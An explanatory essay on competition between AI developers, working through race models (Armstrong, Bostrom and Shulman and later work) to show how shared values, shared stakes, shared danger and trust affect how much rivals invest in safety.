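# Shared purpose among competing AI developers and its effect on safety investment

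## The claim that shared purpose makes a race safer

An AI race is a competition to be first to reach some capability in artificial intelligence, where being first brings such a large advantage that it is worth giving up some safety for speed. People usually have in mind a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete in this way, and states may do so too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the idea of a race with China took hold in the United States, where an official commission in 2024 proposed something like a new Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

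Races to build very powerful AI worry people because hasty work could end in disaster. One proposed remedy is for the competing developers to share a purpose. A developer that would welcome a rival's success almost as much as its own has little reason to take risks to finish first, so it should take more care. It might even stop competing and help the rival.

### Why a developer that fears disaster may still cut safety

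Making an AI system safe takes time and money. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company that wants a safe system has to curate its data, test the system, study its likely effects on society and be ready to postpone or abandon it. Some precautions also reduce performance. A self-driving car with a low speed limit, for example, is safer but slower. Delay is a further disadvantage in a race because the first company to finish may keep its methods secret, tie customers to its product, and secure scarce chips and researchers before anyone else.

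Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave an example at the Council on Foreign Relations. Shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because its staff were unsure how safe the model was and did not want to set off a race. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic is describing its own good behaviour here, but it is easy to believe that the delay hurt the company commercially. It is also easy to believe that the harm was limited, since Anthropic missed an opportunity but stayed in the race.

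A small example shows the temptation to skip safety tests. Suppose that two developers, Ash and Birch, are equally close to a powerful AI, and that each can launch immediately or spend some months testing first. A tested AI is safe, while an untested one has a one in five chance of causing a disaster. Only the first launch counts. If both developers test, or neither does, each has an even chance of launching first. If only one tests, the other launches first three times in four. Each developer scores 100 points if it launches first without a disaster, L points if the other does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Ash can then expect the following scores.

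| | L = 0 | L = 50 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Only Birch tests | 60 | 72.5 | 85 |
| Only Ash tests | 25 | 55 | 85 |
| Neither tests | 40 | 60 | 80 |

In the column where L is 0, losing to Birch is as bad for Ash as a disaster. If Birch tests, Ash expects 60 points from skipping the tests and 50 from running them, because skipping lets it win three times in four and it still avoids a disaster four times in five. If Birch skips the tests, Ash expects 40 points from skipping and 25 from testing. Birch is in the same position, so both launch untested and expect 40 points each, although they would each have expected 50 if both had tested. They do this even though both have taken the disaster into account and judged its probability correctly.

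Fear of disaster does limit how far developers will cut safety. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on the subject, notes that a developer with no safety at all would be racing to take over a world worth nothing, and so would often accept a lower chance of winning a better one. In the example, if an untested AI caused a disaster three times in five, skipping the tests would be worth 30 points against a careful rival and 20 against a careless one, while testing would still be worth 50 and 25, so both developers would test. The temptation to skip tests arises when the risk is serious but moderate enough that a developer can talk itself into taking it.

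Game theorists call the situation in the first column a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute this view to people who want their own country to race, but dispute it. Many people in the industry accept something like it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build ways to slow AI development if needed. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). They acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Although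 they agreed about the danger, these employees of rival companies still turned to a government for help.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that shared purpose helps has four steps.

1. Cutting safety raises a developer's chance of winning.
2. The temptation to cut grows with the gap between what the developer expects from winning and what it expects from losing.
3. Common aims, or a share in the rival's gains, narrow that gap.
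4. Common aims and shared gains therefore raise safety investment, and they can make it rational for a developer to withdraw.

In the table, when L is 100, Ash does not mind who wins and tests whatever Birch does. When L is 50, Ash tests only if it expects Birch to test. With these invented numbers, Ash always skips testing when L is below 40 points, always tests when L is above 75, and in between does whatever it expects Birch to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calls the underlying quantity enmity, written e. It runs from 0, when a rival's safe success is as good as one's own, to 1, when it is as bad as a disaster. In this example, e is 1 − L/100.

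In the table, goodwill towards the rival most helps a careful developer with a careless rival, whose payoff rises from 25 points to 85 as L rises from 0 to 100. The payoff of a careless developer with a careful rival rises only from 60 to 85. Askell and colleagues call the loss that a developer risks by taking care alone its *exposure*, and they note that greater enmity would increase it.

Withdrawal needs a little more. Suppose that neither developer is going to test, but that Birch would test if Ash left the field. Ash gets L points for certain if it leaves, 40 + 0.4L if it stays and skips the tests, and 25 + 0.6L if it stays and tests alone. Leaving is the best of the three once L passes about 67. OpenAI's 2018 Charter follows this logic in promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, a suitable project that came close to AGI first. The argument depends heavily on Birch testing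 once it is alone. If Birch would rush even without a competitor, Ash's departure only removes the one developer that might have tested.

The idea owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a chapter on collaboration in *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a "race dynamic" in which each project fears that another will overtake it. In his account, how far competitors put speed before safety depends partly on how close the race is, how many projects are competing and how far they share the same aims. Bostrom recommended giving teams more of a stake in each other's success, for instance through cross-investment.

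Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gave the fullest short statement of the claim three years later. It argued that developers who expect a full share of the gains from AI, whoever builds it first, have less reason to put speed before safety and should find it easier to cooperate. The means Bostrom suggested included cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures and pledges of collaboration. This was a hopeful aside in a mostly worried discussion. Bostrom's main concern was that if developers publish their code and methods, more of them will compete closely, and none will be able to pause without losing its lead. A commitment to openness could therefore give rivals a share in the gains while also making the race closer.

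Economists have since found a case in which a tighter race does no harm. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models laboratories that publish every finding about capabilities immediately. No laboratory can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying, and all slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and that companies keep some research private. Bostrom's worry applies to this partial openness, where rivals are close and a lead is still worth having.

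The premise that cutting safety gives a developer an advantage has drawn some doubt, though it looks the most obvious of the four. In comments on Bostrom's chapter that appear in *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage thought it unclear that safety and capability are separate in practice. Customers may prefer careful companies, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. Askell and colleagues, including Brundage, add that late entrants often do well because they can learn from the leader's research and wait until the regulations are clear. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They expect such pressure to be weaker on AI companies, because buyers cannot easily judge the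 safety of a complex model and much of the harm may fall on third parties.

The premise holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage and the penalties for carelessness are small or slow. Otherwise, developers have no temptation to be careless, so shared purpose can't make the race safer by reducing it.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

People who hope for a safer race often use "alignment between the labs", "common interests" and "trust" interchangeably. Such terms cover at least four different relations between competitors.

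Developers have *shared values* when they want the same outcome from advanced AI, whoever builds it, so each counts a rival's success as good in itself. They have a *shared stake* when each has a claim on the gains from the other's success, through ownership, a pledge or a treaty. A stake works even on an entirely selfish developer because it pays the loser. Either can raise L in the example, so they are easy to confuse, but they fail in different circumstances. A stake can lapse or go unpaid, while a developer's values may change or may never have been what it claimed.

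A *shared danger* is a disaster that would strike both developers whichever of them caused it. In the example, Ash and Birch share a danger from the start but still skip the tests. The effect of a shared danger depends on how bad the disaster is compared with losing. The enmity scale can mislead here because it measures how a developer values a rival's success relative to disaster and to its own success. Suppose Ash still gives a win by Birch 0 points but rates disaster at minus 300. Birch's success is now three quarters of the way up from disaster to Ash's own success, so enmity is 0.25, the same as if Ash had come to value a win by Birch at 75 points on the old scale, even though Ash feels no more goodwill towards Birch than before. Low enmity may come from goodwill or from dread, and an observer who sees only how a developer behaves may be unable to tell which.

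*Trust* here means expecting the rival to be careful. It is a belief about the rival's conduct and competence, whereas the other three concern what a developer stands to gain or lose. Askell and colleagues separate trust from incentives for the same reason, defining it as confidence that others will cooperate, though they add that trust and incentives tend to strengthen each other. The model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) illustrates the difference. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot reliably observe whether a rival has stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will quit. Laboratory behaviour is consistent with this, as participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adjusted their choices to whether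 their opponent had just played safe.

### Four cases

In the first case, two developers have identical aims, but each thinks the other is careless. L is 100, so neither minds who wins. Ash believes that Birch will skip the tests, and that Birch's AI would then have a three-in-five chance of causing a disaster, compared with one in five for Ash's own untested AI. If Ash tests, it expects 55 points, because Birch will probably launch first and probably cause a disaster. If Ash skips the tests, it expects 60. Ash therefore skips them, believing this is better for everyone, and Birch, which believes the same about Ash, skips them too.

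This can happen even without extreme beliefs. Bostrom pointed out that a developer which stops for six months of safety work in a close race may hand its lead to someone less careful. In a note to the same paper, he remarked that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are. So even a field full of altruists might race hard, and none would withdraw, because each trusts itself most to be careful. These developers already hold common values, so declaring them would not help, but better evidence about each other's precautions would.

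Two developers with opposed aims might each own half of the other. If they care only about money, each collects the same sum whoever wins, and enmity is zero. But opposed aims usually concern what the AI will do and who will control it, and shares in a company do not divide that. If profit makes up half the value of winning and control the other half, the winner gets 75 points (half the profit and all the control) and the loser gets 25. Losing is then worth a third as much as winning, which is too little in the example, so both skip the tests. If profit made up four fifths of the value, losing would be worth two thirds as much as winning, and each would test if it expected the other to. The same cross-ownership can therefore determine whether two firms that want revenue run the tests, but have almost no effect on two governments that want supremacy.

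Enemies who both fear extinction are the hardest case to judge, because different models give different results for them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. Catastrophe can be far worse than defeat in this model. If it is severe enough, both states pause out of self-interest, even if the winner would take everything. If it is less severe, a mutual pause holds only if each state trusts the other to keep it, and if it is less severe still, both race. In an uneven case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. When the winner gains a smaller advantage, catastrophe does not have to be as severe for a pause to be stable, so a shared danger and a shared stake can reinforce each other.

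The companies in Gan's model also face a common catastrophe, and they still race. Gan assumes, based on a forecasting scenario, that three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, and asks what could make them go that fast. Under a common rule on how much computing power each may put into research, they would take 69 months. At the 18-month pace, another month of delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.083. Impatience and each laboratory's disregard for the losses it imposes on the others would explain forgoing a month of delay that reduced the hazard by about 0.0075. The contest for the prize has to account for the rest, and that is the part shared purpose could shrink.

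The two results are compatible because the models assume different losses for the developer in a catastrophe. In Gan's model, a company loses only its stake in the future market. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the loss can be many times what winning is worth. Even so, fear of catastrophe may not keep firms from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster. When evenly matched, they pause while their technology is only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, but race once it is far ahead.

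Founders who agree on everything but want the credit may be the most familiar case to anyone who has worked in a laboratory. They share values, fear the same disaster, trust each other's engineering and may share stock, but they cannot both be first. In the example, if credit makes up a fifth of the value of winning, each founder tests regardless of what the other does. At a half, each tests only if the other does, and at seven tenths neither tests. Askell and colleagues count an unwarranted focus on relative gains among the misconceptions that hinder cooperation, but wanting to be first is often a real preference rather than a misconception. A joint project could credit both founders, which would satisfy those who want credit but not those who want it alone.

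## How much safety indifference buys in the basic race model

Ash and Birch had only two options, and their scores were made up. To measure how much a given fall in enmity increases safety, a model has to let developers be slightly more or less careful. Armstrong and colleagues built one in a 2013 report, and researchers have extended or disputed it in many later models of AI races. When the journal *AI & Society* published the report in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues added that its lessons for safety depend on the results holding up in more realistic models.

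In the basic race model, lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster unless the risk is already zero. The size of the reduction depends on what the teams know about one another's abilities. In one case, two teams that hardly care which of them wins still cause a disaster two-thirds of the time.

### The rules of the race

In the basic race model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents the talent, money and other resources that determine how fast it could go without precautions. Capabilities are random and independent, with every value from 0 to a ceiling μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety, and the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Once a team has won, only its own safety level affects the risk of disaster. That level is its chance of success, so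 a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues exclude values of e above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

Low enmity may come from low stakes as well as from goodwill or dread. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, observe that even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners on the next fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives an example of dread. When the physicist Arthur Compton heard during the Second World War that an atomic bomb might set the oceans alight, his first thought was that it would be better to live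 under the Nazis than to accept any chance of ending mankind, which on this scale is an enmity close to zero.

The ceiling μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.5, the ablest possible team scores −0.5 when it takes every precaution, and loses to a team with no ability that takes none and scores 0. If μ were 3, the ablest team could take every precaution and still beat most of the field. The calculations below use 0.5 unless they give another figure, so they describe a race in which recklessness greatly improves a team's chance of winning. Nobody has measured μ or e for real laboratories, and the percentages illustrate how the model behaves; they are not forecasts.

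Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

### Teams that know nobody's capability

In a blind race, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what money and staff they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would lead to a solution. All the teams face the same decision, so they choose the same safety s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

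Now let one team shave a tiny amount ε off its safety. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is the chance that its best rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The cut therefore brings an expected gain of ε × es/μ. It also has a cost. In the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to be safe by ε, which costs ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

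es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

With two teams and μ at 0.5, the teams choose a safety level of 0.25/e, where e is enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. The chance of disaster is 75 per cent at an enmity of 1, 50 per cent at 0.5, and zero at 0.25, so reducing enmity below 0.25 makes no further difference.

If two teams, Ash and Birch, have an enmity of 1 and Birch starts out fully safe, Ash's best reply is to lower its safety to about 0.77. Birch's best reply to that is 0.60, Ash's next is 0.48, Birch's is 0.39, and they continue down towards 0.25. At that level each team expects a payoff of 0.125, a quarter of the 0.5 each would expect if both stayed fully safe. At an enmity of 0.25, safety doesn't fall, because Ash's best reply to a fully safe Birch is to be fully safe too.

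Because the formula for safety divides by enmity, a step of a given size towards indifference raises safety more when enmity is already low. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.9 raises safety only from 0.25 to 0.28, while lowering it from 0.35 to 0.25 raises safety from 0.71 to 1. If real races behave at all like this, gestures of goodwill between hostile states will do little for safety, and the largest gains will come from gestures between rivals who already half share a purpose.

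The number of teams matters as much as enmity. Five teams choose a safety of 0.1/e, so the chance of disaster is 90 per cent at an enmity of 1, 80 per cent at 0.5 and 60 per cent at 0.25, the level at which two teams are perfectly safe. Five teams are completely safe only if enmity is 0.1 or less. On the 100-point scale of the earlier example, each developer would have to value a rival's success at 90 points or more, compared with 75 for two teams. Teams are less cautious when there are more of them because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, which happens one time in five when there are five teams.

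Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. In their formula, a merger reduces the danger in two ways, because it lowers both the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e). Trust has no effect in the model, because in equilibrium every team already correctly predicts how careful the others will be and cuts safety anyway. Building trust could lower the danger only in ways the model leaves out, for example by making an agreement possible.

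### Teams that know every capability

In a race with public information, every team knows who is ahead and by how much. Let Δ be the leader's capability advantage over the next team. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking would give the laggard an expected payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win would give it (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore won't overtake as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

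The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake. Its safety is Δ/e, or 1 if its lead Δ is at least as large as the laggard's enmity e. With a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.1 if the laggard's enmity is 1, 0.2 if it is 0.5, and the maximum of 1 if it is 0.1.

The overall risk of disaster is the average risk across all possible leads, weighted by their probability. When enmity, e, is at least as large as μ, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). When e is smaller, the formula has an extra term, + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), because some leaders are far enough ahead to reach complete safety. For two teams with μ = 0.5, the risk is about 83 per cent at an enmity of 1, 67 per cent at 0.5 and 42 per cent at 0.25.

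Each figure is higher than its counterpart in the blind race. A leader benefits from knowing that it is far ahead, but two teams that know they are nearly level also know that a small difference in safety will decide the race, so they cut almost all of their safety. At an enmity of 0.25, the blind race is perfectly safe, but with public information three quarters of all pairs are close enough for the leader to take some risk.

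In the remaining quarter of cases, the laggard in effect concedes. It could overtake by cutting corners, but it would rather see the leader finish safely. With two teams, the laggard never concedes at an enmity of 0.5 or more, because no lead can exceed 0.5. It concedes 25 per cent of the time at an enmity of 0.25, and 64 per cent of the time at 0.1. This is the closest the model comes to withdrawal. The laggard doesn't help the leader, but its restraint allows the leader to be careful. The less the laggard minds losing, the smaller the lead needed for it to concede.

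### Teams that know only their own capability

Laboratories usually know more about their own progress than about their rivals'. Under private information, each team therefore chooses its level of safety based on its own capability, which Armstrong and colleagues write as x. They assume that more capable teams end up with higher scores, so the most capable team always wins.

With two teams, a team of capability x wins with probability x/μ. If it cuts its safety by ε, it overtakes any rival whose score was higher by less than ε. How many rivals that is depends on how tightly the scores bunch together. If safety rises with capability at a rate of s′, scores rise at a rate of 1 − s′, and the cut overtakes rivals in a band of capability ε/(1 − s′) wide. The chance that the rival lies in that band is ε/((1 − s′)μ), and overtaking it is worth es. The cost is ε in the x/μ of cases where the team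 would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost gives

es = x(1 − s′).

Safety proportional to capability, s = x/(1 + e), satisfies this equation. With n teams, the solution is s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are more careful because they are more likely to win and have to live with the result.

For two teams, the chance of disaster when μ is 0.5 is 1 − 1/(3(1 + e)), or about 83 per cent at an enmity (e) of 1, 78 per cent at 0.5 and 73 per cent at 0.25. Here are the chances of disaster under all three assumptions, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues and rounded to whole percentages.

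| Enmity | Two teams, blind | Two teams, public | Two teams, private | Five teams, blind | Five teams, public | Five teams, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 83 | 83 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 | 78 | 80 | 83 | 86 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 42 | 73 | 60 | 67 | 79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 19 | 70 | 0 | 39 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 67 | 0 | 5 | 60 |

The paper became known mainly for its claim that information makes a race more dangerous. The blind race is indeed never riskier than the others, but whether public or private information is worse depends on the technology. Under private information, a serious risk requires every team to be weak, which soon becomes unlikely as μ grows, while under public information it requires only that the two best teams be close. If μ is 3 and enmity is 1, two teams cause a disaster about 15 per cent of the time with private information and 30 per cent with public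 information. In the more reckless race in the table, private information is at least as dangerous as public information, and most of the possible benefit of goodwill is lost.

### Almost indifferent, and still unsafe

As enmity (e) approaches zero, the danger disappears from the blind race and the race with public information, but not from the race with private information. With e = 0, the private-information formula gives a two-thirds chance of disaster for two teams and 58 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this limit, but it follows directly from their result that a team's safety is x/(1 + e), where x is its capability. Moving from perfect hostility (e = 1) to near-perfect indifference only doubles a team's safety, from half its capability to all of it, and capability in this race never exceeds 0.5.

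The formula gives a strange result at exactly zero, where winning is worth no more to a team than a rival's win, because complete safety by every team is also an equilibrium. If all its rivals are fully safe, a team can't improve its outcome by being less safe.

Even the slightest enmity makes teams abandon full safety, starting with the weakest. Suppose that two teams (n = 2) are fully safe and that enmity (e) is 0.01. A team with almost no capability almost never wins, so it loses very little by lowering its safety, and it gains a small chance of a victory that it slightly prefers. The same reasoning applies to every team with a capability below e(n − 1), which here means 0.01, or one team in fifty. Once those teams cut safety, slightly more capable teams start losing to rivals that are both weaker and less safe. Preventing a careless rival from winning gives them a much better reason to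 cut than enmity does. They cut just enough to regain the lead, which puts slightly more capable teams in the same position, and so on up to the most capable.

No team would gain by raising its safety alone. At an enmity of 0.01, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety of about 0.40, wins four times in five, and has an expected payoff of about 0.41. If it alone took every precaution, it would lose to any rival. The rival's safety would average only about 0.25, so the team's expected payoff would fall to about 0.25. Even a small extra precaution would drop a capable team to the bottom of the ranking, because the scores of all possible teams lie within 0.005 of one another. These teams resemble the two developers with identical aims who each thought the other careless, except that here the suspicions are correct.

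Safety unravels in the model only because the first teams to cut it respond to tiny gains. At an enmity of 0.01, the most that any team could gain by being the first to abandon complete safety is one twenty-thousandth of the value of a safe win. A fine, a pang of conscience or a slight risk of exposure would outweigh that. At an enmity of 0.5, the same gain is one eighth, and deterring it would take a serious penalty. So even where near-indifference cannot produce safety by itself, it makes an agreement to be safe very easy to enforce. Armstrong and colleagues hint at this when they say that better coordination might let teams agree to leave the equilibrium altogether.

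The trap also requires a race without luck. In the model the highest score always wins, so the weakest team has nothing to lose by being careless. If luck gave it even a modest chance of winning as it stood, carelessness would put that chance at risk, and a tiny enmity would not be enough to tempt it. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who add luck to the model, find that safety becomes complete as enmity goes to zero. The 67 per cent figure is therefore best read as a warning about one mechanism, in which competitors of unknown ability cut corners to stay ahead of somebody worse. The figure also shrinks quickly if skill counts for more, falling to about 8 per cent when μ is 2.

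### If safety does not always cost speed

Because a team's score is c − s, every precaution slows the team down. Miles Brundage doubted this premise in *Superintelligence 28*. He mentioned market incentives and the researchers themselves, many of whom had signed an open letter on AI safety, which suggested that they cared about safety for its own sake. He thought the race model was probably too simple to fit reality, and valued it mainly for exposing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

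The model can include part of this objection if we assume that the first 40 per cent of safety does not slow a team down, because an AI without it would not sell, and that further safety slows a team as much as before. In a blind race, no team would then choose a safety level below 0.4. Two teams at full enmity (e = 1) would choose 0.4 instead of 0.25, and their chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 60 per cent. But teams would still choose 0.25/e whenever that was above the floor, so enmity would have to fall from 1 to 0.625 before it made any difference. Brundage's point therefore implies a safer race, but also less benefit from shared purpose. Teams would still be tempted to skip precautions that customers cannot see.

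One participant in the reading group replied that none of this changes where people should direct their efforts, because nobody needs to act where the market already rewards safety, and the cases worth attention are those where incentives work against it. That is reasonable advice about priorities, but it does not answer Brundage's question about how common such cases are. Brundage later moved at least partly towards the other side, co-authoring the paper with Askell and colleagues that argues competition could weaken companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly.

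A discovery might also reduce how much precautions slow teams down. If it halved the speed lost to each precaution, teams in a blind race would double their safety, up to the maximum. Halving their enmity would have the same effect, so in this model a good technical result can improve safety as much as a large diplomatic success. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive tool from a research centre on AI governance, raises the question of whether such breakthroughs always make AI systems safer. In the basic race model they never make matters worse, though in some later models they can.

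### If one team is friendlier than the other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and acknowledge that one could relax this assumption. Relaxing it matters for the argument about shared purpose because a developer can change its own attitude more easily than its rival's.

In a blind race between Ash, who is now completely indifferent, and Birch, whose enmity is still 1, the model gives Ash a safety of 0.75 and Birch about 0.58. Birch wins seven times in nine, and the chance of disaster is 38 per cent, about half the 75 per cent that two hostile teams would face. It is even lower than the 50 per cent they would face if each had an enmity of 0.5. Ash's indifference reduces the risk partly by making Birch more careful. Because Ash is slow and careful, Birch is likely to win without much effort, and so has more to lose from its own carelessness.

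When capabilities are public, one-sided goodwill can fail to improve safety. The leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the laggard's enmity, because the laggard decides whether to overtake. If Ash leads by 0.1 and Birch's enmity is 1, Ash can choose a safety level of only 0.1 without being overtaken, however fond it is of Birch. At any higher level, Birch would take even fewer precautions and overtake. Lowering Birch's enmity would immediately allow Ash to be safer. A friendly leader may therefore improve safety a good deal by giving the laggard a reason to be friendly in return, but merely declaring its own friendliness has no effect.

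Polborn starts from different assumptions and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In that model, the competitor that most wants to win determines how reckless all the competitors are, no matter how moderate the others are.

### If there is more than one winner, or disaster is not equally bad for all

Polborn's result differs from that of the blind race mostly because the two models make different assumptions about what happens after someone wins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the first AI determines the outcome for everyone, and only its maker's precautions matter. In Polborn's, every competitor has a product on the market, and the least restrained of them sets the risk for all. Today several companies sell powerful systems at the same time, which fits Polborn's model better, although a sudden breakthrough by one of them could still produce something like a single winner. If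 losers can cause disasters too, Ash's indifference adds much less safety, because Birch may do the damage whether it comes first or second.

In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, a reader of the paper raised a related doubt. Developers will probably build many less capable AIs first, each valuable, so a company wants to be ahead for most of the race and not only at the end. This spreads the prize over many smaller contests. Each might tempt a company to cut corners less than a single large one would, but there would be many more occasions to do so.

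The model also gives every team a payoff of 0 in a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), who extend the model to pledged profits in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, note that this treats a disaster as equally bad for all teams, as it might be if it led governments to ban the technology completely. Many accidents would harm some groups more than others. If most of the harm falls on the public, a developer might rate a disaster at 25 points on the scale where its own success is 100 and a rival's is 50. Losing to the rival is then 50 points worse than winning and a disaster is 75 points worse, so the developer's enmity is 0.67 instead of 0.5. In a blind race between two such teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 63 per cent, even though each team still rates its rival's success at 50. Making developers liable for harm to outsiders would reverse this, and in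 the model would have the same effect as teams caring more about each other's success.

A disaster might instead ruin mainly the company that caused it. Its rival would survive and might gain its customers. If a rival's disaster is worth half as much to each team as its own safe win, and enmity stays at 1, the chance of disaster in a blind race between two teams falls from 75 to 50 per cent. Each team has less reason to hurry because a careless rival's disaster would hurt it less. This does not apply to extinction, which no rival would survive.

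### If teams can change their minds

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once, before the race runs. Armstrong and colleagues justify their equilibrium by describing teams that gradually cut their precautions in response to one another, but the mathematics includes only the final choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* distinguishes such one-shot games from races in which firms can respond as they go.

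In *ai arms race*, another reader objected that a laboratory's investment in safety may change radically over time, and may rise steeply once its leaders believe their current work could be catastrophic. The reader therefore distrusted the finding that teams are more dangerous when they know their own capability. The objection has force because a laboratory that learns how powerful its system is usually also learns something about how dangerous it is, while in the model it learns only how likely it is to win.

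The single choice also rules out behavior that could make the race safer. A team that cannot respond to its rivals cannot punish one that breaks a promise, so it cannot hold anyone to complete safety, even when enmity is low and the gain from cheating is trivial. A developer that sees a rival close to the goal also cannot stop work and send its engineers to help, because the game has no later move in which to do so.

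## What later models and experiments add

In the basic race model, each developer commits to one level of safety before the race begins, and rivalry is the only reason to hurry. Later researchers let developers wait, stop or change how much computing power they put into research. Some also added motives for speed unrelated to winning, such as impatience. Researchers can then ask how much racing would remain if no developer cared who won. The answers range from none to all of it, depending mainly on which other motives researchers include and how dangerous they assume the technology to be.

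### When developers can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can delay using a dangerous technology until they understand it. A state's knowledge has three levels, and in each period it has a fixed chance of rising by one. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe. Before that, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster, so e is the same enmity parameter as before.

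Suppose both states have reached the second level. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects −e/2. One of them could instead deploy the weaker version. Let p be the probability that this ends the race at once, and let d be the probability that it ends the race in disaster. Deploying replaces an expected loss of p × e/2 with an expected loss of d, so it is worthwhile only if e exceeds 2d/p. At or below that level of enmity, both can wait until the technology is safe.

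If d is 1 per cent and p is one in eight, close to values that Stafford and colleagues plot, the limit is 0.16. Up to that limit, the chance of disaster is zero. Just above it, both states deploy the weaker version, and the chance jumps to about 7.5 per cent if each state has a 1 per cent chance per period of learning more. Imperfect goodwill can therefore be enough to prevent disaster, but a small loss of goodwill near the limit can sharply raise the risk. These figures describe the best case, because the model can have several equilibria and Stafford and colleagues follow the safest. Two states that expected the worst of each other might settle on a more dangerous one.

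Most changes to this model can make the race either safer or more dangerous, but higher enmity never makes it safer. Enmity matters most for a state that has fallen behind. A laggard with moderate enmity waits because its poorly understood technology is too risky to use, while one with high enmity and a reasonable chance of winning takes that risk. It may become more careful if it catches up, since it can then compete with a safer version. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to overtake an American weapons programme, while Russia might.

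Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. If the chance is above 20 per cent, they use only the weaker version when they are level. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start deploying a version they had avoided. Friendly rivals are more exposed to this problem than bitter ones, because bitter rivals would often have deployed the dangerous version anyway, and making it safer then simply lowers the risk.

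### Luck, and what rivals know about each other

A team that is behind can respond to its position only if it knows it is behind. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early account of the race with luck, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) ask whether this knowledge makes a race safer. They keep most of the basic model's rules, but a higher score only improves a team's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. When m is 5, a team that leads by 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time. The basic model is the case where m is infinite and the smallest lead always wins.

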